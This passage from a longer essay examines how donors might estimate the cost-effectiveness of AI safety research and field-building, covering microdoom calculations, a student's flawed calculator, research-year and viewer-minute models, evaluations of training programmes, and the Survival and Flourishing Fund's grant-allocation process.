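Taylor then added a correction based on how much worse the field would do at half its size, which people may find easier to estimate. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10 percent chance of averting disaster and 500 would have a 7 percent chance. The 1,000 researchers add an average of one in 10,000 each to the chance of success. If each extra person adds a fixed fraction less than the one before, the next researcher adds only one in 26,000. Logarithmic returns give nearly the same answer, one in 23,000.

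Another commenter doubted that anyone can write down such a curve. An organisation built around a brilliant researcher might solve alignment even if that researcher would have no chance alone. In that case, returns rise before they fall, and the next researcher can contribute more than the average one.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* repeats the mistake that Shulman corrected, dividing the field's total effect by its headcount. Its median case assumes that 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50 percent chance of lowering the probability of extinction by five percentage points. That comes to two microdooms per researcher-year, and the author concludes that a person would have to earn and donate £62.5 million a year to do as much good through global health. The low case assumes that 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1 percent chance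 of lowering the probability by one point. That comes to 0.0005 microdooms per researcher-year, one four-thousandth of the median estimate.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* contains both kinds of calculation side by side. One of its models assumes logarithmic returns, a field of 350 people and an ideal size of 100,000, at which the field would have lowered the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points:

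> effect of one more career ≈ 20 points ÷ (350 × ln 100,000)

On this curve, one more person would lower the probability by 49 microdooms. On the same curve, the existing 350 people have together lowered it by about 10 percentage points, or 290 microdooms each, so the average effect is six times the marginal effect. Another model in the post divides those 10 points among the 350 people, which gives a mean of 286 microdooms. That mean describes people already in the field, and a newcomer can't expect to have as large an effect. A third model assumes that growth to 10,000 people would lower the probability by another 10 points and that every newcomer would contribute equally, which gives 10 microdooms each.

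The post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom, worth $40 million at $5,000 per life. But its logarithmic model depends heavily on the size of the field. Using the September 2025 count of 1,100 people lowers that model's estimate from 49 microdooms to 16. All three models also assume a risk above 20 percent, far higher than most of the survey medians.

### The $5 million calculator

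In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, who was choosing between AI safety and earning money to donate, published *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026). The student wanted a cautious lower bound and chose these defaults:

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of the risk removed per doubling of work | 5% |
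| Total work by the field | 15,000 researcher-years |
| Working years between graduation in 2029 and AGI | 3.6 |
| The same years, adjusted for a beginner's productivity | 1.7 |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake | 90 billion |
| GiveWell's cost of saving a life | $4,000 |

The 90 billion is an attempt to count future people without reaching astronomical numbers. The student assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2 percent chance in each generation that humanity dies out for a reason other than AI, which gives 165 billion expected future people. The student then halved this number, because an AI catastrophe may not be permanent, and added the people alive today to get about 90 billion. A user who counts only people alive today would get a result about one-eleventh as large.

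The model also reduces the value of the malaria nets used for comparison. There is a 28.5 percent chance that AGI arrives and goes well, in which case it would soon have saved most of the same children anyway, so the donation keeps only a tenth of its value. In the much less likely event of a catastrophe, a saved child gains about two years of life. Overall, a donation to GiveWell's charities keeps 74 percent of its value, which raises the effective cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $5,400.

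By the published estimate, the career does as much good as donating $18.4 million in mid-career, or $5.1 million for each working year. These figures are hard to reproduce. Multiplying the defaults gives about 1,700 lives, worth $6.6 million at $4,000 each, but the post's figure at that price is $13.6 million. In a reply to a comment, the student gives the tractability as 7 percent per doubling, but using that value only raises the total to $9.3 million. The spreadsheet may use other values or contain a step that the explanation omits.

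The sensitivity figures have similar problems. The student correctly reports that lowering the probability of catastrophe from 0.75 to 0.38 percent reduces $5.1 million to about $2.5 million. The post then gives $1 million for a tractability of 3 percent. Lowering tractability from 5 to 3 percent should give $3.1 million, or $1.5 million if the lower probability still applies. The result is approximately $1 million only if tractability starts at 7 percent and the lower probability applies.

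A larger error was in the first row of the table. The student had attributed the 0.75 percent to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member of the group replied that its published estimate was 25 percent and that 0.75 percent was lower than its most optimistic member's forecast. The result is proportional to this input, so using the real estimate multiplies the result by 33, from $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. The student did not know where the wrong figure came from and had probably not checked it while using the AI model Claude to find sources. In May the student added a warning that other numbers were likely to be wrong too, and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

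The figure of 0.75 percent is still reasonable as a sceptical assumption, since it lies between the medians of the superforecasters and the domain experts. The assumed date of AGI does more to weaken the argument that the result is a lower bound. The default of 2033 was attributed to a Samotsvety forecast that does not exist, and the group's latest forecast was from January 2023. If AGI arrives in mid 2030, a student who graduates in May 2029 gets about one working year at a beginner's productivity, and the career is worth roughly a fifth as much as under the 2033 default. A donor can avoid this loss by paying someone who is already trained.

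### A worked example

A donor can do the central calculation in a few lines. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, each doubling of work removes 5 percent of the risk, and the field will have done 15,000 researcher-years of work by the time it matters. Under logarithmic returns:

> effect of one more researcher-year = *P* × *t* ÷ (*X* × ln 2)

Here *P* is the probability, *t* is the share removed per doubling and *X* is the total work. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, one more researcher-year is 1/(0.693 × 15,000), or about 1/10,400, of a doubling. A full doubling removes 5 percent of the risk, so the extra year removes about 0.00048 percent of it. Multiplying by the 10 percent probability gives 0.48 in a million, or about half a microdoom.

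If a researcher-year costs $250,000, then $1 million funds four researcher-years and averts about 1.9 microdooms. That is equivalent to saving about 15,000 lives at $65 each, counting only people now alive. GiveWell's top charities spend roughly $5,000 to save a life. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, the cost rises to about $1,700 per life, which is still less than the cost of saving a life with malaria nets.

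Other published inputs reverse that comparison. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction from all causes over the century, and that a project costing $1 billion a year would remove 1 percent of that risk. Over 100 years, $100 billion would then avert 100 microdooms, or 0.001 per $1 million, about 2,000 times less than in the worked example. The lower risk accounts for a factor of 10, and the rest comes from the assumption about how much risk money can remove. With these inputs, saving a life costs at least $130,000.

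Donors can use microdooms without agreeing on the size of the future, but they may still disagree about how long high risk will last. Two donors may agree on how much a project will lower this decade's risk, but if one expects high risk to continue for centuries, that donor will think the project does much less for humanity's overall chances.

### What a researcher costs

Employing a researcher costs more than the researcher's salary, because the employer also pays for managers, administrators, offices and computing. One reader of the 2026 calculator had left out these costs, assuming that giving $50,000 does as much good as being a researcher who earns $50,000. MIRI budgeted about half of its 2019 spending for research staff. At that ratio, a researcher with $125,000 in pay and benefits costs $250,000 to employ.

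Published figures vary because they measure different things. 80,000 Hours has used about $100,000 per worker per year in rough comparisons between causes. The Oxford group's $1.8 million per career would pay for 18 years of work at that rate, or about seven years at $250,000 a year. In a 2018 survey, organisations in the effective altruism movement valued a junior hire at $450,000 and a senior hire at $3 million over three years. These figures are estimates of what a hire was worth to the organisations, although they are sometimes quoted as costs. Dividing a researcher's estimated impact by them therefore gives a ratio of two value estimates, not impact per dollar spent.

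The donor needs to know the cost of one more researcher, which can be lower than the full average cost if the organisation already has a manager with time to spare and an empty desk. It can also be higher, because newcomers take up the time of those who supervise them and read their work, as a commenter pointed out on *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, which introduces another online calculator. If a beginner is 0.3 times as productive as the average researcher and takes 5 percent of the time of a supervisor who is 2.5 times as productive as the average, the supervisor's lost work is worth 0.125 average researchers, which cancels over 40 percent of what the beginner adds.

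### Who would have done the work

A new researcher's impact depends partly on who would have got the job otherwise. The 2026 calculator assumes that 30 percent of a new researcher's work would not have happened without them, a figure its author admits is a judgement not based on measurement. As evidence that newcomers are not fully replaceable, the post cites applications to the MATS training programme, which are growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of people working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. These figures could also support the opposite conclusion, because more applicants per job should make each one easier to replace. A newcomer is harder to replace if most of the extra applicants are unsuitable.

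The calculation is different for a donor, because a donation can create a new job. Suppose the job goes to Ana, who leaves another safety organisation. That organisation replaces her with Ben from a third, which replaces him with Carla, who used to work outside the field. If everyone is as productive in the new job as in the old one, the field gains only Carla's work, so the calculation should use Carla's productivity rather than Ana's. If Ana's old organisation can't replace her, the field gains only whatever Ana does better in her new job.

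The donation is worth more when the new position directly brings in somebody from outside, or when it lets a researcher do much more useful work than before. A donor should therefore ask what the intended hires are doing now, as well as whether another funder would pay for them.

### Differences between researchers

The 2026 calculator's figure for a beginner's productivity comes from a 1989 study of professors at Norwegian universities. The more prolific half produced almost 85 percent of the publications, so the other half averaged 0.3 times the overall mean per person. The student assumed that new AI safety researchers are as productive as this less prolific half for their first two years. The top fifth of the professors produced half of the publications, or 2.5 times the mean per person. A trivial paper and a breakthrough each count as one publication, so these figures probably understate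 how much people differ in impact.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes a much more unequal field, in which 10 percent of the people account for 90 percent of the impact. Under this assumption, a person at the 10th percentile averts 14 microdooms, the median person averts 31, and a person at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is still below the mean of 286.

Taylor argues that a person who doesn't know how their impact will compare with others' should use the mean, because they might turn out to be one of the few who have the most impact. The same applies to a donor who can't tell good researchers from mediocre ones. But a donor who funds only people whom better-informed funders have passed over should expect less than the mean, because the most productive researchers are the most likely to find money elsewhere. In the model where a tenth of the people have 90 percent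 of the impact, everyone else averages a ninth of the mean.

### Which inputs move the answer

The table starts from the worked example, at 1.9 microdooms per $1 million, and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Microdooms per $1 million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.38% to 25% | 0.07 to 4.8 | 66-fold |
| Total work by the deadline | 200,000 to 8,000 researcher-years | 0.14 to 3.6 | 25-fold |
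| Productivity relative to the average | 0.3 to 2.5 | 0.58 to 4.8 | 8-fold |
| Cost of a researcher-year | $500,000 to $100,000 | 0.96 to 4.8 | 5-fold |
| Risk removed per doubling | 3% to 10% | 1.2 to 3.8 | 3-fold |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 30% to 100% | 0.58 to 1.9 | 3-fold |

The probabilities are the superforecasters' median and Samotsvety's estimate. The 200,000 researcher-years come from the low case with 10,000 people working for 20 years. The 8,000 come from projecting the 2025 count of technical staff five years ahead. A commenter tried the highest cost in a similar calculation.

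Tractability ranks near the bottom only because people have published few guesses about it, most of which derive from Shulman's comment. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the entire field's reduction in the probability of extinction at 0.01 percentage points in the low case and 2.5 points in the median case. That 250-fold range would put tractability first.

A donor choosing between two groups that do similar research on the same danger needs to compare only their productivity, their cost and the share of their work that would have happened anyway. The donor can investigate all three, and an estimate of the risk would not help with the choice. For example, one group might employ average researchers at $200,000 a year each, and another might employ researchers 1.8 times as productive at $400,000. For $1 million, the first provides 5 average researcher-years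 and the second provides the equivalent of 4.5. But if half of the first group's work would have happened anyway, compared with a tenth of the second's, the donation adds 2.5 researcher-years at the first group and 4.05 at the second.

### Two problems within alignment

Comparing different problems again requires some of the inputs that are hard to estimate. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, argued that the next dollar does more good in work on making advanced AI good for animals than in AI safety, and in 2026 turned that argument into a model. The model assumes that the progress a dollar buys on either problem is inversely proportional to the cost of solving that problem. It also assumes that the animal work matters only if people solve alignment and the aligned AI would be bad for animals without that work.

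Dickens guessed a 12 percent chance that people solve alignment and a 30 percent chance that the resulting AI would not be good for animals by default. Solving the animal problem would be 3 to 30 times cheaper. Each dollar spent on it would also attract others, with a total effect of 1 to 10 dollars, whereas alignment is already popular enough that the model gives it no such bonus. If both ranges are skewed towards high values in the usual way, their averages are about 12 and 4:

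> 0.12 × 0.3 × 12 × 4 ≈ 1.7

A dollar therefore makes 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on alignment (90 percent range 0.22 to 5.1), after allowing for the cases where that progress is useless. This ratio depends only on the relative cost of the two problems, so it isn't affected by the absolute cost of solving alignment, which Dickens could only place between $1 billion and $1 trillion.

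Progress on the two problems may not be equally valuable, so Dickens also compared their effects on animals alone. The animal work came out 2.7 times as good for animals as general alignment work, with a range of 0.34 to 7.9. If the animal work attracts no other money, general alignment work comes out 1.5 times as good. This comparison leaves out alignment's effects on people.

Dickens considered the most uncertain input to be the ratio of how bad a future with indifferent AI would be for animals to how good the other future would be. The default ratio is between 0.01 and 0.1, assuming the good future would be close to ideal. Dickens thought a ratio of 100 or more was also defensible, for instance if the good future were fairly ordinary and the bad one spread wild animal suffering across the universe. With the model's other defaults, a ratio above about 2.3 would make alignment work harmful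 to animals on average, because a 30 percent chance of the bad future would outweigh a 70 percent chance of the good one.

Dickens already believed that campaigning to pause AI development was better than additional alignment research, but was unsure how it compared with the animal work. The model did not make the animal work look dramatically better than alignment research, and Dickens took this as weak evidence that the campaign was better than both. The model contains no estimate for the campaign, so this ranking depends on Dickens's earlier belief that the campaign beats alignment research by a wide enough margin.

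## Cost-effectiveness measured from programme records

A donor who pays a researcher's salary can work out roughly how much research the money buys. Workshops, courses and video channels are mostly meant to change what other people do, so *c*, the work added per dollar, is harder to estimate. These programmes record what they spend and whom they reach, but the evaluator still has to estimate how much those people changed and how much they would have changed anyway.

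### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and training nonprofit, commissioned models of its own programmes and a few others. The models count quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time research done today by a scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the formula for one participant:

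> QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × total over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The evaluator calculates this once with the programme and once without it. The difference, added up over all participants, is the programme's benefit.

Scientist-equivalence depends on career stage. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. For undergraduates, the model combines the chances of seriously pursuing safety research, entering a top PhD programme and finding a research job. In a simplified example, ten undergraduates each have a 2 percent chance of becoming scientists, and a $200,000 course ensures that any who do will work on safety for 58 years instead of on something irrelevant. The course yields 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 QARYs, before discounting.

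The center's intermediate results allow a reader to retrace its estimate for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference:

> 570 participants × 2.1 × 0.073 × 4.15 years ≈ 360 QARYs

- The workshop cost $110,000, or about $200 for each of roughly 570 participants.
- The average participant counts as 2.1 scientists, because some are professors.
- The workshop makes the average participant's later research more relevant by 0.073, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. That is equivalent to one participant in 140 switching from a useless topic to one worth 10, while everyone else carries on as before.
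- Research loses 20 percent of its value for each year of delay. Together with smaller reductions for productivity and for people leaving AI, this shrinks a 60-year career to the equivalent of 4.15 years today.

The Center for AI Safety also applied the method to student programmes. For comparison, it estimated the value of paying a scientist or a PhD student to study trojans, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when given a particular trigger.

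| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical prize for work on AI that avoids seeking power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
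| Scientist, 1 year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| PhD student, 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

### Why the workshop comes out ahead of the scientist

The center attributes the gap mainly to cost per participant. A workshop participant yields about 1/130 as many QARYs as the funded scientist but costs 1/2,500 as much. The cost is low because universities and companies already pay the participants' salaries. The workshop only has to redirect some of their research, whereas the donor who funds a scientist pays for everything.

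The advantage therefore depends on how much research the workshop redirects. The workshop would do no better per dollar than the scientist if its effect were equivalent to one participant in 2,700 changing topic, instead of one in 140. Among 570 participants, those rates amount to about 0.2 and 4 people respectively. Following up one workshop could hardly distinguish the two, since researchers often change topics anyway. The center got its figure by asking practitioners what participants were working on and how the programme might influence them. It calls this method "not robust" and recommends comparing participants' research before and after the programme with that of a control group.

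The relevance weights matter just as much. The center gives research on trojans a weight of 10 and research on power aversion a weight of 100. The hypothetical prize offers $15,000 less in awards than the real one but yields 19 times as many QARYs, because its topic is more relevant. Directly funding a scientist who costs $250,000 and works on a topic weighted 100 would yield about 3,400 QARYs per $1 million, as many as the workshop. The center says plausible disagreements about relevance could change a programme's impact more than a thousandfold.

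One reader asked how a year of funding for the scientist could produce 84 years of research. One of the modellers explained that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic with a weight of 10, which makes 100 QARYs before small reductions for timing and productivity. The PhD student gets the same two factors of ten, but a student's work counts for a tenth of a scientist's, and the student is only about half as productive and does much of the work years later. Another reader found that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one, and asked where the tenfold ability came from. With average ability, the scientist would yield only 17 QARYs per $1 million. The workshop's advantage over direct funding therefore depends on assumptions about an unusually good and expensive scientist.

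The table's figures are also averages, and an additional dollar can achieve much less. The cheaper workshop differs from the real one only in offering $75,000 less in awards. The extra $75,000 adds 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. The social event has the best average but can't use much money. The center concludes that a donor with a sizeable budget would probably want to support several of these programmes.

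### The center's judgement of itself

The center was evaluating its own programmes, with weights that reflect its own view of which research matters. The top five rows of the table are its programmes or variations on them, but its summer course, which it had already discontinued, comes second to last. The Atlas Fellowship, run by someone else, comes last. The modellers had not been able to discuss their inputs with its main organisers, and tried to compensate by making optimistic assumptions. Atlas also had aims besides technical safety research, and QARYs don't count those aims.

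Most inputs are guesses that the modellers made "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted to be consistent with each other. One reader asked which inputs came from programme data and which from the center's own opinions. The models leave out interactions between programmes and assign no value to work by politicians or lobbyists. The center wanted the models to support its decisions without determining them.

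One of the most important inputs is the 20 percent discount rate, which the center justifies by the rapid growth of new research fields. Early work on a subject has few competitors and can shape later work. At this rate, a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who expects better AI models to make research 20 percent more valuable each year would instead value a year of research today at 0.23 of a year done eight years from now. Changing the rate doesn't affect how the professional programmes rank against each other, because they all influence research immediately. It can change whether they rank above student programmes, and at a low enough rate the undergraduate stipends rank highest.

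### Counting minutes of attention

Abramovitch and Austin use a simpler unit to rank YouTube channels and other video projects about AI safety, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

> QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three factors give the total time that people spent watching. The evaluators got this from the creators where they could, and otherwise used public view counts and assumed that viewers watched a third of each video. The other three factors are judgements:

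- *Audience quality* is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and usually between 1 and 10 for a channel. A video watched only by the US president might score a billion.
- *Fidelity* is how well a minute of the video conveys something important, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, whose videos on AI safety are the best known.
- *Alignment of message* runs from −1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to what the donor wants people to hear.

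Channels are ranked by QAVMs divided by cost. Costs include unpaid work at the creator's market rate, and income from advertisements and sponsors is subtracted. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVMs per dollar. The best results came from channels that earned money and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

Advertising looks much less cost-effective. Promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, while paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. That becomes 24 QAVMs per dollar if an American viewer counts three times as much as the average person. These figures exclude the cost of making the video.

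Much of the channels' advantage comes from the quality weights. The evaluators first estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes and that it had cost $1 million. That is 32 minutes per dollar, about four times as many as advertising buys. Multiplying by the audience weight of 12 raises the advantage to nearly fiftyfold. A high weight is reasonable for people who chose to watch a technical video, and several people said they worked in AI safety partly because of Miles, but nobody has measured whether the weight should be 12 or 4. Austin considers the rankings more reliable than the absolute figures.

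These are also averages over past videos, which may not predict the next one. The channel AI in Context ranked very high because of one hit, and its manager warned that the next video would probably do worse. The second long video cost slightly more than the first. By the end of 2025 it had been watched for 419,000 hours, compared with 1.4 million for the first, which had been out three months longer.

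### From 18 to 389

The day after the ranking appeared, Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips from interviews about AI on TikTok, disputed its figure of 18 QAVMs per dollar for those clips. Trazzi calculated 389, using a much higher viewing time and a cost of $8,000 instead of $24,000, and also thought the combined quality weight should be about 1 instead of 0.1.

| Disputed input | Evaluators | Trazzi | Effect on the result |
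|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | Their own estimate | Creator's figures | about 7-fold |
| Cost | $24,000 | $8,000 | 3-fold |
| Quality weight | 0.1 | 1 | 10-fold |

The first two rows account for the rise from 18 to 389, if the weights stayed the same. Only viewing time is a factual question, and the platform's records can settle it.

Trazzi counted only the four weeks of work funded by a grant of $2,000 a week. Abramovitch replied that the clips had taken about 13 weeks, so the cost should be $26,000. Otherwise, creators could improve their score by not paying themselves for a while. For a donor, Abramovitch has the better argument, because Trazzi was asking for $2,000 a week and future clips will cost that much even if the early ones were free. Using Trazzi's figure for viewing time and Abramovitch's for cost, the clips produce about 120 QAVMs per dollar, a little below the good channels.

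The quality weight remains a matter of opinion. Abramovitch thought that people scrolling through short videos were a poor audience and that clips of other people's interviews conveyed little. Trazzi answered that most of the viewing time came from clips longer than a minute and that 88 percent of the audience was over 25. Trazzi first rated the clips' fidelity at 0.9, then halved that rating after learning that the evaluators had given a respected podcast only 0.5. This suggests that a careful person who doesn't know how others have used the scale can be off by a factor of two.

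Miles's objections mix facts and judgements in the same way. Miles corrected the viewing time from 32 million minutes to 46 million. The other two changes were judgements, to count 97 million minutes from videos made for another channel, Computerphile, and to replace the $1 million cost with about $300,000 in grants. All three changes together would raise the result about 15-fold, but the factual correction accounts for only a factor of 1.5. Austin explained that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work.

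The unit is also disputed. Dickens argued that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first, and ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. The TikTok clips then came first, with 217 views per dollar, six times as many as the next channel. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video. Asked to choose, Abramovitch would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. At that rate, returns diminish slowly, with a minute of the long video worth a little over half as much as a minute of the short one.

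Rational Animations ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness both with and without the quality weights, and ninth out of ten by views per dollar. It had spent $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. A donor can be fairly confident that its past videos were an expensive way to get attention, though they may have been better than others at persuading people.

Minutes watched and view counts don't show whether people acted afterwards. Trazzi pointed to a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to write to their political representatives. It had about 80,000 views and led to some 2,000 emails, far more than a video on the same theme by the much larger channel Rational Animations. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly with newspapers and magazines, reported survey results showing that, on average, 22 percent of respondents came to see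 AI as an existential risk and still did later. Measurements like these could replace some of the guessed weights, at least for campaigns meant to produce a particular action or belief.

### Trainees who might have come anyway

Training programmes can count how many graduates work in AI safety, which is a measure closer to the goal. But applicants are already interested in the subject, and many would have entered the field without help. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, for example, advertises that 25 percent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but according to Thomas-Walters it doesn't define such roles or explain how it got the figure.

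AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on a research project for a few weeks, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up 101 former participants. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it, not counting work from the camp itself. The assessors then removed people with earlier research experience in related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. They concluded that 5 to 10 percent of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

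At 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. The assessors' middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000. Only 24 of 249 past participants answered a survey, and four of them called the camp pivotal. On the pessimistic assumption that it was pivotal for no one else, the rate is 1.6 percent and each new researcher costs about $38,000 to $190,000. The camp's organisers paid for the assessment, and the directors of the firm that carried it out had attended the camp, though the main investigator had no such connection.

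BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* shows how much cost-effectiveness depends on the definition of success. The course accepted 342 of 450 applicants and cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. Eighteen of the students worked on AI safety at the start, and 123 did by 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied, and BlueDot believes the course only helped them get there sooner or do better work. It thinks most of the other 20 would not have entered without the course. The cost is about £1,400 per newcomer, but about £7,500 for each person who might not otherwise have joined. The second figure is too pessimistic if the course saved the other 85 much time. If it brought each of them into the field six months earlier, it added more than 40 years of work.

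MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced researchers, surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them, or 46 percent, answered. Of those who answered, 78 percent were working on alignment, in a job or independently. The share among all alumni would be 36 percent if none of the others were doing so, and 90 percent if all of them were. Respondents also said in 78 percent of cases that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but this figure combines two quite different levels of confidence.

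Thirty percent of the alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this suggests that MATS selects people who were determined to enter the field anyway. However, someone may be eager to join because they couldn't do the research without a mentor. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might otherwise have done, 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent with one. People could give several answers, so at most 37 percent mentioned independent alignment research of either kind.

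A later survey had 123 respondents, nearly all in AI safety. MATS treats these results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills and 30 mentioned a stronger résumé. Better skills add to the work the field can do. A stronger résumé may only help one candidate get a job that another would have done equally well, although it also saves employers time in finding good people.

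Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed, to find out how many graduates would have entered the field anyway. If the two groups were about equally promising, the programme probably caused any later difference in their careers. The applicants' scores already exist, and public profiles show where most of them work now. To find out whether someone equally good would have filled the same jobs, evaluators would have to ask employers who they would otherwise have hired.

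MATS has plenty of potential subjects for a study. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 programme, around 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers. Most programmes are much smaller. Reliably detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share of people who work in safety takes about 100 people in each group, so programmes with 15 or 30 places would have to pool their data.

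Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. Another commenter, who had worked with the training programme ML4Good, objected that a course with 15 places may exist mainly for its three best participants, and that the proposed comparison of people near the cutoff would not measure its effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the course. Both could be right, and a donor could still use a comparison near the cutoff to judge whether paying for extra places is worthwhile. ML4Good published its own assessment in response to the audit, with costs and response rates, and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

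### Exchange rates between units

A donor can use these units to choose between some projects of the same kind, because the uncertain factors cancel. Two workshops for the same researchers on the same topic have the same discount rate and relevance weight, so a donor can compare their costs and attendance. Two channels with similar audiences and videos of similar length differ mainly in minutes per dollar.

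Choosing between a workshop and a video channel requires an exchange rate between QARYs and QAVMs. At 200 QAVMs per dollar, $1 million buys 200 million QAVMs. To match the funded scientist's 170 QARYs, the channel would have to produce one QARY for every 1.2 million QAVMs. To match the workshop, it would have to produce one for every 60,000.

There is very little evidence for such a rate. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Suppose each is an average scientist whose career is worth 4.15 years today, on a topic with a weight of 10. Together they provide about 125 QARYs. On the evaluators' first figures, and with a message fully aligned with the donor's, the videos had produced about 380 million QAVMs, or about 3 million per QARY. But Abramovitch had asked only around 50 people about their favourite creators. If the videos had inspired 30 careers,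 the rate would be 300,000 QAVMs per QARY, and if those people also worked on topics weighted 100, it would be 30,000. The channel could therefore be less cost-effective than the scientist or more cost-effective than the workshop.

That estimate also leaves out viewers who never become researchers. A video that persuades voters to support a safety law may have a large effect, but it produces no QARYs in the center's models. Scott Alexander's survey offers exchange rates between a video explainer and a researcher, but its respondents were also guessing at the effect of videos.

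## Expert scores turned into allocations

A funder can ask experts how much good the next dollar to each applicant would do, then use software to turn their answers into grants. This avoids the need for units like research years and viewer-minutes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes tens of millions of dollars a year this way, and calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of its 2025 round, and Dustin Moskovitz joined him for the main round of 2026.

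### From curves to grants

For each round, the fund recruits about a dozen part-time experts, called recommenders. They read applications and, for each applicant they evaluate, draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. They choose the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which another dollar does no good, and the shape of the decline in between.

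Suppose a recommender has $1 million to give to two organisations, and both curves are straight lines. A's curve starts at 10 and reaches zero at $1 million. B's starts at 6 and reaches zero at $2 million. The first $400,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. After that, the software divides the money so that the next dollar is worth the same at both. If *a* and *b* are the two grants in millions of dollars:

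> 10 − 10*a* = 6 − 3*b*, where *a* + *b* = 1

A receives about $538,000 and B about $462,000. Changing one feature of B's curve at a time gives these splits:

| B's curve | Grant to A | Grant to B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $538,000 | $462,000 |
| Starts at 8 instead of 6 | $429,000 | $571,000 |
| Reaches zero at $4 million instead of $2 million | $478,000 | $522,000 |
| Falls slowly at first and then faster (a parabola) | $446,000 | $554,000 |

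B gains more when its starting value rises by a third than when the amount of money it can use doubles, because a $1 million budget never reaches the far end of the curve.

Funders draw the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much they value letting that person direct the next dollar. If A and B were recommenders instead of organisations, a funder with $1 million would give A $538,000 to distribute. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), participants can simulate many ways of delegating the money. Recommenders revise their curves as they discuss applicants with each other, and the funder can adjust the final amounts.

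The size of a grant is a poor guide to where another donor should give. In the example, A gets the larger grant, but the next dollar is then worth 4.6 at either organisation. Of a second million, A would get $231,000 and B $769,000. Anyone with the curves can run this calculation for a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommended funding beyond the amount Tallinn was giving, to help organisations find other donors.

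### One enthusiast or general approval

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the S-process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like. Suppose two recommenders, Dana and Eli, rate three projects. Each project can use $500,000, and every dollar up to that amount is equally valuable.

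| Project | Dana's value | Eli's value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 |

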